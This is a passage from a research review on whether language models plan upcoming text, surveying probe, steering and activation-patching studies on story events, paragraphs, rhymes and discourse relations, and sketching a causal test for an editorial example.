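The method has a precedent in work on grammar. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) sampled completions of ambiguous sentences and used the share that fit each reading to measure the weight the model gave it. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, apply the idea throughout a response. They sample ten continuations after each sentence and record the proportion that end in a certain behavior, such as complying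 with a harmful request. They then train and score their probes on that proportion instead of on the outcome of the original response.

Small changes in wording can apparently have large effects. In one of their examples, the model complied in 70% of continuations after a sentence that began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% after one that began "Alright, so I need to". With ten continuations per sentence, this gap could easily be due to chance. But *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) also found single tokens that abruptly changed GPT-3.5's confidence in its final answer. A discourse label may depend just as heavily on one word, such as whether "but" or "so" follows unit 5.

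Twenty draws give only a rough estimate. If 12 of 20 answer the objection, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the sample does not show that a reply is more likely than not. For training, it may be better to use the computation for more prefixes than for more draws per prefix. He and Jiralerspong found that eight answers per prompt gave most of the benefit of sixteen, and that adding prompts helped more than adding answers. Many draws are more useful in the test set, where the estimate for each prefix serves as the standard.

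The continuations also need labeling rules. Some may continue unit 4 ("object to losing their parking"), so the horizon has to start where that unit ends. A text that stops without a reply counts as unanswered. The sampling settings must match those of the study, since a different temperature (how strongly the program favors likely tokens) can change the proportions. Labeling errors that are equally common for both outcomes pull the measured rate toward 50%, and sampling more continuations will not correct this.

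Resampling can also be used to estimate I(Y;X), the upper limit in the inequality. Suppose the chance of a reply is 90% after half of the prefixes and 10% after the other half. Without the prefix, the odds are even, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. With the prefix, about 0.47 bits remain, so the prefix supplies 0.53 bits. If a linear probe on the hidden state extracts 0.30 bits and a text-only baseline extracts 0.20, the hidden state has made more of the information usable, but the probe still misses 0.23 bits. With few draws per prefix, this method overestimates the limit, because small samples make the outcomes look more certain than they are.

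## What probes find about text not yet written

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 test what a language model's activations reveal about text it has not yet written. They try to predict events, paragraphs, outlines, final answers or single tokens. None predicts upcoming RST or PDTB labels, so they do not directly test whether a model represents a coming concession or piece of evidence. They do show how far ahead the activations carry information about the text, and one also shows how much of this information an ordinary text encoder can get from the prefix.

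### Events in stories

The story experiment by Jung and colleagues comes closest of the five to testing discourse structure, because its labels describe what a stretch of text does in the story rather than which words it contains. The four models were OLMo 3.1, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-6 Sol marked 23,355 main events in their 2,000 stories, nearly 12 per story. About 55% of the events changed something within a character, 26% changed a relationship or social structure, and 58% changed the outside world. More than a third did at least two of these.

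A program supplied the labels, so the researchers checked their consistency by running it three times on 30 stories. The F-score between runs was 0.71 when only identical stretches of text counted as matches and 0.84 when stretches that largely overlapped also counted. When two runs found the same event, they nearly always gave it the same types (kappa 0.83 to 0.90).

Three people then judged 408 highlighted passages from 30 of OLMo's stories, without knowing which ones GPT-6 Sol had picked. At least two of the three accepted 91.9% of GPT-6 Sol's picks as main events, compared with 4.9% of the descriptive passages mixed in as controls and 28.6% of the harder controls, such as minor actions. The table gives kappa for the types of change, calculated on the 175 events that all three people accepted.

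| Type of change | Among the three people | GPT-6 Sol and the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Within a character | 0.579 | 0.628 |
| Between characters | 0.552 | 0.764 |
| In the outside world | 0.590 | 0.849 |

The second column has an advantage because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. But GPT-6 Sol also agreed with single annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other. The labels seem good enough for this purpose, although events that all three people accept are probably the clearest, and nobody checked the other three models' stories.

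The probes estimate how likely a coming event is to have each type. Their score is *average precision*, which rewards a probe for ranking the right anchors first. Suppose that social events follow three of five anchors, and a probe ranks those three first, second and fourth. The share of correct anchors down to each of those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which averages 0.92. A predictor that gives every anchor the same probability scores the base rate, here 0.6. These are the results for the next event, averaged over the three types:

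| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| One text vector for the whole prefix | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average of text vectors for its parts | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Text vector for the last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Length of the prefix | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
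| Base rate | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

The second and third rows are the two main text baselines. The probe beats the better of them by 0.041 (Qwen) to 0.090 (OLMo), and every lead is statistically significant. Still, the better baseline achieves 57% to 81% of the probe's gain over the base rate. Prefix length alone, counted in sentences and tokens, achieves 25% to 42%. A predictor based on the last three sentences beats both main baselines in three of the models. Against the strongest text predictor for each model, the probe's lead falls to between 0.034 and 0.081.

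The probe's lead over the text baselines mostly disappears when it predicts further ahead. In each cell below, the first number is the probe's lead over the base rate, and the second is its lead over the better of the two main text baselines.

| Events ahead | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.229 / 0.090 | 0.213 / 0.041 | 0.282 / 0.081 | 0.190 / 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.141 / 0.027 | 0.158 / 0.016 | 0.215 / 0.012 | 0.112 / 0.008 |
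| 3 | 0.120 / 0.027 | 0.139 / 0.008 | 0.181 / −0.014 | 0.091 / −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.094 / 0.026 | 0.102 / −0.017 | 0.160 / −0.022 | 0.075 / −0.019 |

All four models significantly beat the base rate for at least four events, and Gemma does so for nine. No model significantly beats both text baselines after the first event. OLMo's lead stays close to 0.027 for the next three events, so a study with more than 100 test stories per model might find a small real effect. In Gemma and Mistral, the text vectors are slightly ahead from the third event on.

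Jung and colleagues suggest that the story so far limits what can plausibly happen later but doesn't determine what happens next. For example, if two sisters have quarreled and haven't reconciled, their relationship will probably change at some point. A text encoder can detect this as easily as a probe can.

The lead for the next event could come from a plan, but other explanations assume less. The text vectors come from a general-purpose encoder, and a second language model might do better with the same prefix. The state at the end of an event is also used to predict the next token, and a sentence that opens with a character's name may be more likely to describe a social event. Jung and colleagues accept that the information could be "breadcrumbs", a by-product of the current prediction, rather than preparation for a later one.

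They also tested whether the lead over the text depends on how far the story has progressed, but that analysis could not have produced a significant result. With 1,300 comparisons, the strictest threshold was a p-value of about 0.00004, but their 10,000 random resamples cannot give a p-value below 0.0001.

### Pushing a story toward social events

A trained probe also provides a direction in which to push the model. Jung and colleagues took the weights of the probe for social change in the next event, adjusted them for the scale of each input and shortened the result to a vector **v** of length 1. They then changed the hidden state at one layer, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote:

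new hidden state = old hidden state + α**v**

This is a form of *steering*. The strength α ranged from 1 to 32 times the normal spread of hidden states along **v**. For comparison, they generated stories with no push, a push in the opposite direction, or a push in a random direction.

In OLMo, pushing in one direction raised the share of social events, and pushing in the other lowered it. At strength 16, with 100 stories per condition, the share rose by 17 percentage points or fell by 24, and the average number of social events per story went from 3.6 to 4.6 or 1.4. At strength 32, the share rose by 26 points or fell by 33. The random push lowered the share by 7 to 8 points at these strengths, so it cannot account for the increase and accounts for only part of the decrease.

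At strength 16, the push toward social events increased them, but it also reduced events within characters by 7 points and events in the outside world by 10. At strength 32, seven of the 100 stories pushed toward social events contained no events, and eight had disruptive repetition.

Gemma gave no such control, even though its probe beat the base rate for social events by more than OLMo's did. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, strengths up to 4 had no clear effect. At strength 8, pushing in either direction reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories degenerated. At strengths 16 and 32, all of them degenerated. A different layer or a strength between 4 and 8 might have worked better, but the result shows that a direction can predict well without being usable for control.

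The OLMo result is also weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. The push continues through the whole story, so it resembles a standing instruction to write about relationships. The result does not show that the state at the end of one event normally determines the next event.

### The next paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph. Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to a million texts, and the researchers took its hidden states at the blank line between two paragraphs. They decoded these states in two ways:

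- The *continuation decoder* gives a fresh copy of the model an empty context with a paragraph break, replaces the hidden states at the break with the saved ones, and lets the copy write.
- The *embedding decoder* uses a trained linear map to turn the saved states into a vector of 1,024 numbers, from which a separate program, SONAR, writes a paragraph.

An embedding model then rated how similar each decoded paragraph was to the real one. The continuation decoder scored 0.43 and the embedding decoder 0.55. For comparison, a copy of the language model with an empty context and no saved states scored 0.20, a copy that saw the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and regenerating the paragraph with the full context scored 0.82.

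GPT-4o-mini judged that the embedding decoder produced a paragraph in a related field or closer 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the continuation decoder. But the continuation decoder matched the details at least moderately well in 15% of cases, compared with 3% for the embedding decoder.

The comparison with five tokens favors the decoders, because the copy that is given those tokens is given nothing else from the document. One of the real paragraphs opens "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy". The first few words don't indicate the subject, but the hidden state comes after a whole essay about meritocracy. A text-only baseline that uses the same prefix is missing, such as a linear map from a text vector for the essay so far. Without it, a score of 76% for subject may largely reflect the tendency of consecutive paragraphs to be about the same thing.

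In the same example, the continuation decoder's version also opens "In conclusion, the concept of" but then discusses nothingness, so it kept the paragraph's role but lost its subject. A test of discourse-level plans would look for this result, though a state that had only prepared the words "In conclusion" would also produce it. A natural extension would be to score decoded paragraphs by role as well as by subject, and to separate those with a stock opening from the rest.

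### Whole responses from the end of the prompt

The embedding decoder did worse with outlines. Pochinkov and colleagues had a larger model summarize each text in a few points, then trained a linear map from the hidden states just after the prompt to a vector for the summary. About 54% of the decoded outlines matched the real subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal details. One outline about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, was decoded as "Discovery of small-scale dinosaurs", followed by points about dinosaur anatomy and physiology.

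The partial success with subjects is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompts specified a title and the topics to cover. A state that reflected only those instructions would do as well, as with model C in the Mill Street example. The failure with details is also hard to interpret. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that this small model either does not plan at that scale or does not store the plan in a form that can be recovered with a linear map. SONAR may be partly responsible, since it was built for sentences and an outline is a list of separate points.

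Simpler targets have given better results. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict attributes of the whole response, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps or the choice of a character in a story. They treated successful prediction as evidence that the model had planned the response.

Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information. To test this, they repeated one of the experiments. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A small nonlinear probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. In Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the F-score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer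 but the first. Two of the Qwen 3 models reached about 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and applied *activation patching*. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced its hidden states at the last token, in every layer, with those from the second. If the probe had found information that determines the animal, the first story should now contain the second story's animal. Hanna and Ameisen present the outcome as evidence against equating successful probing with planning.

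A probe could succeed without having found a plan. If the story opens beside a pond, a duck or a frog is likely, and the state at the end of the prompt may well reflect the pond. When the model names the animal, it can attend directly to the sentence about the pond, because replacing the last token's states does not change that sentence. The replacement leaves the other earlier tokens unchanged too, so the experiment cannot rule out that the model stores its choice of animal at several of them, but a probe on the last token would not be evidence for that either.

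Results for response length, another of Dong and colleagues' targets, are especially easy to misread. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen 3 32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on their 12 tasks. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. On most tasks, the probes could not reliably predict the total length of the reasoning from its first few tokens.

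Two tasks were exceptions. One asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and the other asks for the largest sum obtainable from part of a list. In both, a longer input requires longer reasoning, so a probe needs only the length of the input to predict the length of the reasoning. The predictions failed in a third task, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points in a graph. A probe for the length of an essay could take a similar shortcut whenever the prompt specified a length, as the prompts used by Pochinkov and colleagues did.

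### When the information appears

If a model plans a passage well in advance, probes should find traces of the plan before the passage begins. Pochinkov and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B with two-paragraph texts that switched between unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They ran the continuation decoder on up to ten tokens on either side of the paragraph break. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is relatively myopic and forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the break.

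The continuation decoder is poorly suited to testing whether states in the first paragraph encode the second topic. It shows what the model would write next from a given token, and in the middle of a sentence about blockchain, the model would continue writing about blockchain. The output could be the same even if the state also encoded the second topic. A probe trained to identify the second topic from those states would be a fairer test.

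In another experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced single tokens near the break with an artificial break. Placing it five tokens early gave a similarity of 0.45, below the peak of 0.62 at the original break but well above the 0.12 for ordinary tokens before it. A hidden state depends only on the text so far, so the second topic must already have been available from that text. The break often seems to lead the model to retrieve the topic, although the effect varied a lot from token to token. A test of discourse-level plans could therefore get very different results from an anchor on the last word of a paragraph and one on the break after it, so it would be wise to report both.

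Xu and colleagues used a probe to track the final answer during a model's reasoning. In the task about even and odd counts, the model works through the digits one at a time. The table gives the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer after each of the last four digits. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Fourth from last | Third from last | Second from last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
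| Small Qwen model trained on the tasks | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 32B | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Probes could detect the answer only once the count was complete, but on questions about common sense and general knowledge, they could often detect it within the first few tokens of reasoning. On almost all tasks, though, these early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early readings as a vague impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

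The counting task shows that a model can begin a long chain of steps without a readable representation of the result. But the models did little better than chance at this task without written steps, and a hidden state can hardly represent a result that the model has not yet been able to compute. Editorials differ because the writer usually knows the conclusion from the start and has to decide how to support it. The counting result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model plans a concession before writing it.

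### Tasks that need different amounts of looking ahead

How far ahead a model prepares may depend on what it has learned to do. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models of their own on two artificial tasks and measured how much the processing of the prefix had in common with later decisions. They did this without a probe, in three steps:

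1. Compress the hidden states for the whole prefix, from all layers but the last, into one of 256 codes.
2. Compress the last layer's state at each later token into one of 64 codes.
3. Count how often each pair of codes occurs together, and calculate their mutual information.

They then divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, which gives a relative measure between 0 and 1.

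In the first task, the model completed strings that followed the rules of an artificial grammar. The measure fell quickly with distance, to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. A model with more than twice as many parameters showed the same rapid decline.

In the second task, the prompt listed the links of a graph in random order, such as "8 2, 1 11, 11 8", along with some misleading links, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In this example, the answer is "1 11 8 2". The measure did not decline steadily in this task. On short paths, the prefix had more in common with the second intermediate node (8) than with the first (11), as one would expect if the model worked backward from the goal.

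Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that led nowhere, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. When a model wrote one correct path, its processing of the prompt also contained information about the other. On short paths, it contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy, and on longer ones about 1.5 times as much. So a state can favor several good continuations at once. In the Mill Street text, a state before the owners' objection might favor both a rebuttal and a compromise, and a probe that can predict only one role would miss this.

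Ustaomeroglu and colleagues chose this method because they distrust probes, whose scores depend on how much the target varies. A probe makes no errors on a target that never changes, even though the hidden states contain no information about it. Comparing the probe with the base rate corrects for this. Their measure also depends on the target, since mutual information cannot exceed the target's uncertainty. A token that the task nearly always fixes could therefore score close to zero even if the model had prepared it well.

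The compression also loses a lot. Reconstructing the hidden states for short-path prompts from their codes gave an error 75% of the size of the original. More importantly for a claim about plans, the researchers did not compare the model's states with a summary of the text alone. The list of links determines both correct paths, so any predictor that solved the task would show some dependence between the prompt and later nodes.

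For a model trained on web pages, they instead measured which parts of the earlier processing were most informative about the next token and up to five tokens after it. Most of the information came from the later layers and the most recent 16 tokens. This is useful for deciding where to place a probe, but it doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans in ordinary prose.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence about natural language, at least in written reasoning. Their probe predicted each of the next eight tokens from a single hidden state, and they counted a prediction as correct if the real token was among the probe's top five. For the model they had trained, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and generally declined after that, most clearly on questions about knowledge. It declined less on tasks like counting digits, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern. A probe can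 extend such a pattern on its own, just as it could extend 0, 2, 4, 6, so high accuracy on these tasks is weak evidence of planning.

### Tokens, events and steps

The five studies seem to disagree about how far ahead models look. The table compares them.

| Study | Target | Horizon | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Type of a coming event | One event to the end of the story | Base rate and text vectors | Above the base rate for at least four events, above both main text baselines for one |
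| Pochinkov and colleagues | Content of the next paragraph | One paragraph | Its first few tokens, without context | About as informative as five tokens |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Outline | Whole text | Outline by another model that has read the text | Subject often right, details rarely |
| Dong and colleagues, as repeated by Hanna and Ameisen | Animal in the next sentence | One sentence | Patching the last token of the prompt | Readable in some models, but disputed as evidence of planning |
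| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Later decisions | Ten or more tokens in the grammar, up to four in paths | The same measure at other distances | Fast decline in the grammar, none or little in paths |
| Xu and colleagues | Next tokens and final answer | Eight tokens, or the rest of the reasoning | Guessing and answering directly | Mostly a few tokens, or the last step before the answer |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring distance in different units. OLMo's stories have about 1,200 tokens and nine events, so a new event comes roughly every 130 tokens. Four events ahead is more than 500 tokens, over 60 times the eight-token range of Xu and colleagues' token test. Eight tokens is about the length of one EDU in GUM, so a test of discourse relations would have to start roughly where that range ends.

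Measuring in tokens almost reverses the result of the study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. The longest path has four intermediate nodes, each one token long, so the "long" horizon in path finding is shorter than the ten-token stretch over which the grammar model's measure fell to a fifth. The horizon is long relative to the task because it covers nearly the whole answer. The five tokens in the paragraph study measure how much information the decoder recovered, not how far ahead that information lies, and it could concern any part of the paragraph.

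The targets also differ in how specific they are, so converting everything to tokens would not settle the disagreement. Suppose that after "Shop owners object", a model has a 60% chance of answering the objection, and the answer could begin in ten equally likely ways. A probe for the role of the next passage can assign 60% to an answer, but a probe for the first word can assign at most 6% to any one of those openings. Predictions of exact tokens will therefore lose accuracy at shorter distances than predictions of roles or event types, even if both are read from the same state.

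The largest gap in horizon within a single study comes from the choice of baseline, not the unit. Jung and colleagues' probes predict at least four events ahead when measured against the base rate, but one event ahead when measured against a text baseline, with the same stories, states and units. None of the other studies compares its probes with a text baseline for natural prose, so their horizons are best read as distances over which later text is predictable, by whatever means.

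These conversions also suggest that a test with RST labels might succeed for the next few EDUs. Jung and colleagues' hidden-state probes outperformed text vectors over a stretch of roughly 16 EDUs, or a long paragraph, assuming about eight tokens per EDU. Several paragraphs away, text vectors did as well as hidden states, at least for stories with a one-line prompt, so a probe for a passage's role at that distance would have to improve on an already good baseline to provide evidence of a plan.

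## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the model's hidden state and see how the output changes. The experiments closest to discourse-level plans concern either relations already given in the prompt or single words the model has yet to write.

### Activation patching

Bhattacharyya and Wein used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another, on their sentence pairs with "so" and "yet". In simplified form, the procedure is:

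1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and the same sentence with "yet".
2. Run the model on the "yet" prompt and save its hidden states.
3. Run it on the "so" prompt, but replace the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved one.
4. Let the run finish and measure how far the answer has moved from "able" toward "unable".
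5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

To measure the movement, they take D, the model's score for "able" minus its score for "unable" before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

effect = (D after patching − D for "so") / (D for "yet" − D for "so")

Suppose D is 4 for "so", −4 for "yet" and −2 after patching. The effect is (−2 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.75, so the patch moved D three quarters of the way from its value for "so" to its value for "yet".

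In Llama 3 8B, patching at the connective changed the answer only in the early and middle layers, while patching at the last token of the prompt began to change it around layer 15. This is probably because a patch can affect later tokens only in the layers above it. By the middle layers, the last token's state already contains the information it draws from the connective, so patching the connective after that doesn't change the answer. A probe might still find the relation at the connective in those later layers, even though it no longer affects the answer.

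Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping states between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" shows where a model handles the landmark, but not where it handles the language, because both prompts are in English. For a study of rebuttals, the two texts should therefore share a subject and a genre and differ in whether the writer goes on to answer an objection.

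The direction of the swap also matters. Putting a state from the altered text into the original run tests whether the original state is *necessary* for the behavior, while putting the original state into the altered run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behavior. If either of two states is enough to produce a rebuttal, replacing one changes nothing because the other still produces it, but restoring either one brings the rebuttal back. If the rebuttal needs both states, replacing either one removes it, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

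Some models also have backup components that take over when others fail. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a state can be important even if replacing it has little effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can depend on the metric and the method of altering the prompt, and that some alterations seem to push a model outside its normal behavior.

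### Circuits for discourse relations

Miao and Kan (2025) applied patching to discourse annotation in *Discursive Circuits*. In one example, the model reads "Bob is hungry" followed by "so" or "but", and must choose between "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", both of which appear in the prompt. They built 27,754 such items from PDTB, RST and SDRT corpora, using GPT-4o-mini to write the alternative continuations.

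The model was GPT-2 medium, released in 2019, which at first could hardly do the task. After training on the format alone, it was right 46% of the time with the original connective and 58% with the changed one. Further training on separate discourse examples raised both figures to 80%. The results therefore come from a small model that had learned to respond to connectives in this format.

Miao and Kan looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward parts that accounts for the behavior. For each connection, they estimated how much the output would change if the value from the "so" run replaced the value in the "but" run. They used gradients for this, which was about a thousand times faster than patching every connection separately. They averaged the estimates over 32 examples, ranked the connections, and patched the top ones together to measure

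faithfulness = ΔL(patched) / ΔL(full)

Here ΔL is the score for the original continuation minus the score for the alternative. ΔL(full) is measured on the whole model with the "so" input, and ΔL(patched) is measured on the "but" run with the chosen connections restored. On average, the model favored the right continuation by 7.07 after the original connective and by 6.59 after the changed one. For an item with these values, faithfulness is −6.59 / 7.07, or −93%, before any connections are restored. It reaches 90% when restoring connections raises ΔL(patched) to about 6.4.

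Circuits for single PDTB relations reached roughly 90% with about 200 connections, around 0.2% of the model. Randomly chosen connections achieved almost nothing at that size and began to help only above 1,000. A second baseline, a circuit for working out who receives the beer in "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to", leveled off at about 50%, so a good part of the effect may come from general machinery for choosing the next word. This baseline matched or beat the discourse circuits on two easy relations, conjunction and equivalence. The discourse circuits had larger leads on contrast, concession, reason and result, the relations that matter most in an argument.

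The PDTB circuits also worked on items from the RST and SDRT corpora. With about 200 connections, they nearly matched circuits that Miao and Kan had found directly on those corpora, though SDRT was harder, with only 50% faithfulness at 100 connections. This is limited evidence of a shared representation, because Miao and Kan built the RST items by translating each RST label into a PDTB label with its own connective. Evidence, motivation and cause all became "reason", which goes with "because". The transfer shows that the model's response to "because" carries over to other kinds of text, but not that the model distinguishes evidence from motivation. The task also does not use the RST tree.

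Any two PDTB circuits for different relations also shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, and the amount of overlap did not predict how well one relation's circuit worked on another relation. They look more like circuits for using a connective than separate circuits for concession and cause.

The main limitation for a study of plans is that the prompt supplies the relation. In the Mill Street text, the same test would give the model units 1 to 5 and the word "but", then have it choose between the sales on Oak Street and the proposal to begin with weekends. A model can pass by recognizing which option opposes the owners' fear. Like the probing tests on finished text, this test does not distinguish model A, which prepares its reply in advance, from model B, which does not.

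In a smaller experiment, Miao and Kan left out the connective. Disrupting the comparison circuits then changed the model's completions more than disrupting other circuits did, so these circuits may also matter when a relation is unstated, although the second sentence was still written in advance.

### Words chosen in advance

In experiments on rhyme, the model chooses the later word itself. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began.

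When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model tended to write about "a powerful habit" instead, and the words before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending. Injecting a feature for "green", which did not rhyme, could also produce a line that ended in "green". Across 25 poems, an injected word ended the line 70% of the time. However, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that this is a small number of examples from a single closed model, which outsiders cannot check.

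Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, which finished the couplet with "a crunchy habit". They found no early feature that met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised.

Although it improvised elsewhere, the same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" late in the line. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens earlier. After Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

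Hanna and Ameisen examined how planning changes with model size in five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of a model's internal activity into separate features, each ideally representing one concept. In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote "an" in a sentence about financial records.

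That model chose "an" correctly in more than 80% of cases. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the other two were in between. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying such features by five made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default.

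Hanna and Ameisen address the possibility that the model simply stores "an accountant" as one phrase. They found similar planning for "is" and "are", as in a sentence that must end "there is 1" because four of five dogs have left. A model is much less likely to have stored "there is 1" as a unit.

### Rhymes in open models

The Qwen models did less planning on couplets, which require planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed with them about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different sound. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme in roughly 40% of cases, and some of the words before it also changed. These results meet the condition for forward planning.

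To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the changed one, then had the model complete each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed wording did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original did.

The circuits suggest why. Near the end of the second line, the model detects that a rhyme is due, attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves the sound. A few exceptions occurred at short range, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

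Ma and Rui compared probes with patching in three families of models, up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme better at the line break than at the next token. They also took five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and swapped hidden states between them at a single token. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other first line when they patched every layer at that token.

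| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the state at the line break. In the other models, a probe could find the rhyme there, but changing that state made almost no difference because later tokens got the rhyme directly from the word "fright". When Gemma 3 27B was patched one layer at a time, patches at the rhyme word lost their effect around layer 30, while patches at the line break began to have one. The line-break effect peaked at 63% in layer 33.

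Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads. Replacing the outputs of any one head had no measurable effect, but replacing only what all five carried from the rhyme word to the line break redirected the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak effect. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. As a further control, they replaced the model's state at the rhyme word with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather, and the other rhyme almost never appeared.

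These experiments test only forward planning. In all five published examples, the second line opens with the same words whether or not the patch is applied, so the examples provide no evidence that the coming rhyme shapes the start of the line.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer each model, they averaged its hidden states over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the hidden state at one token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

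To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. If the earlier words in that line had been chosen to lead to the rhyme, the model should produce a word with the same rhyme sound more often than chance. This happened in all the models. Lines that the models had written under steering led to their new rhymes nearly as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

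### What the rhyme studies agree on

Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui both find that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break to produce the rhyme, while the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models depend on the last word before it. They disagree about whether an effect at the last word counts as planning. Maar and colleagues treat it as evidence of a plan stored there. But a model that picks its rhyme only at the last moment must also attend back to "fright", and would rhyme with "fear" if the state there were changed to match. Patching every layer at that word is close to editing the word itself. Since both kinds of model would show this effect, evidence of planning has to come from the positions between that word and the rhyme.

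The studies conflict on those words. Maar and colleagues find backward planning in every model, while Hanna and Ameisen find little in couplets, although both tested Qwen 3. Their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model toward the new rhyme when it completed the line, and a strong push could hide a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line, so only the wording could produce the effect.

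One weakness of their test is that lines ending in "pain" and lines ending in "sing" also differ in subject, so a vector made from them may change what the second line is about, and the subject may then make the rhyme more likely. The model may also prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words of the line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually contributed toward the end of the line, which would fit Hanna and Ameisen's short-range features. The safest reading of both studies is that these models often prepare a rhyme a few words ahead but rarely shape a whole line around it.

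They also seem to disagree about how large a model must be to plan. Maar and colleagues report planning from 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find reliable success with "an" only at 14 billion. Much of this gap comes from their different standards of evidence. Maar and colleagues steered models toward a different answer to a question and counted any shift between "a" and "an" as evidence, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models chose the right article without steering. A weak influence could well appear in small models and become reliable only in larger ones. The best current models may plan considerably more than any of the open models in these studies.

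### A causal test for the Mill Street text

A discourse version of these experiments would ask whether a state at the end of unit 3 leads the model to answer an objection that it has not yet raised. Suppose that a model has written units 1 to 3, and that a probe at this point predicts a rebuttal better than a text-only baseline does. The test could then go as follows:

1. Find a second text that matches the first in subject, genre and the roles of its passages so far, but whose sampled continuations seldom answer the objections they raise.
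2. Save the hidden states at the same point in the second text, and put them in place of the first text's states at the end of unit 3. Leave all other tokens alone.
3. Sample many continuations with and without the replacement. Record whether each one raises an objection and whether it answers it.
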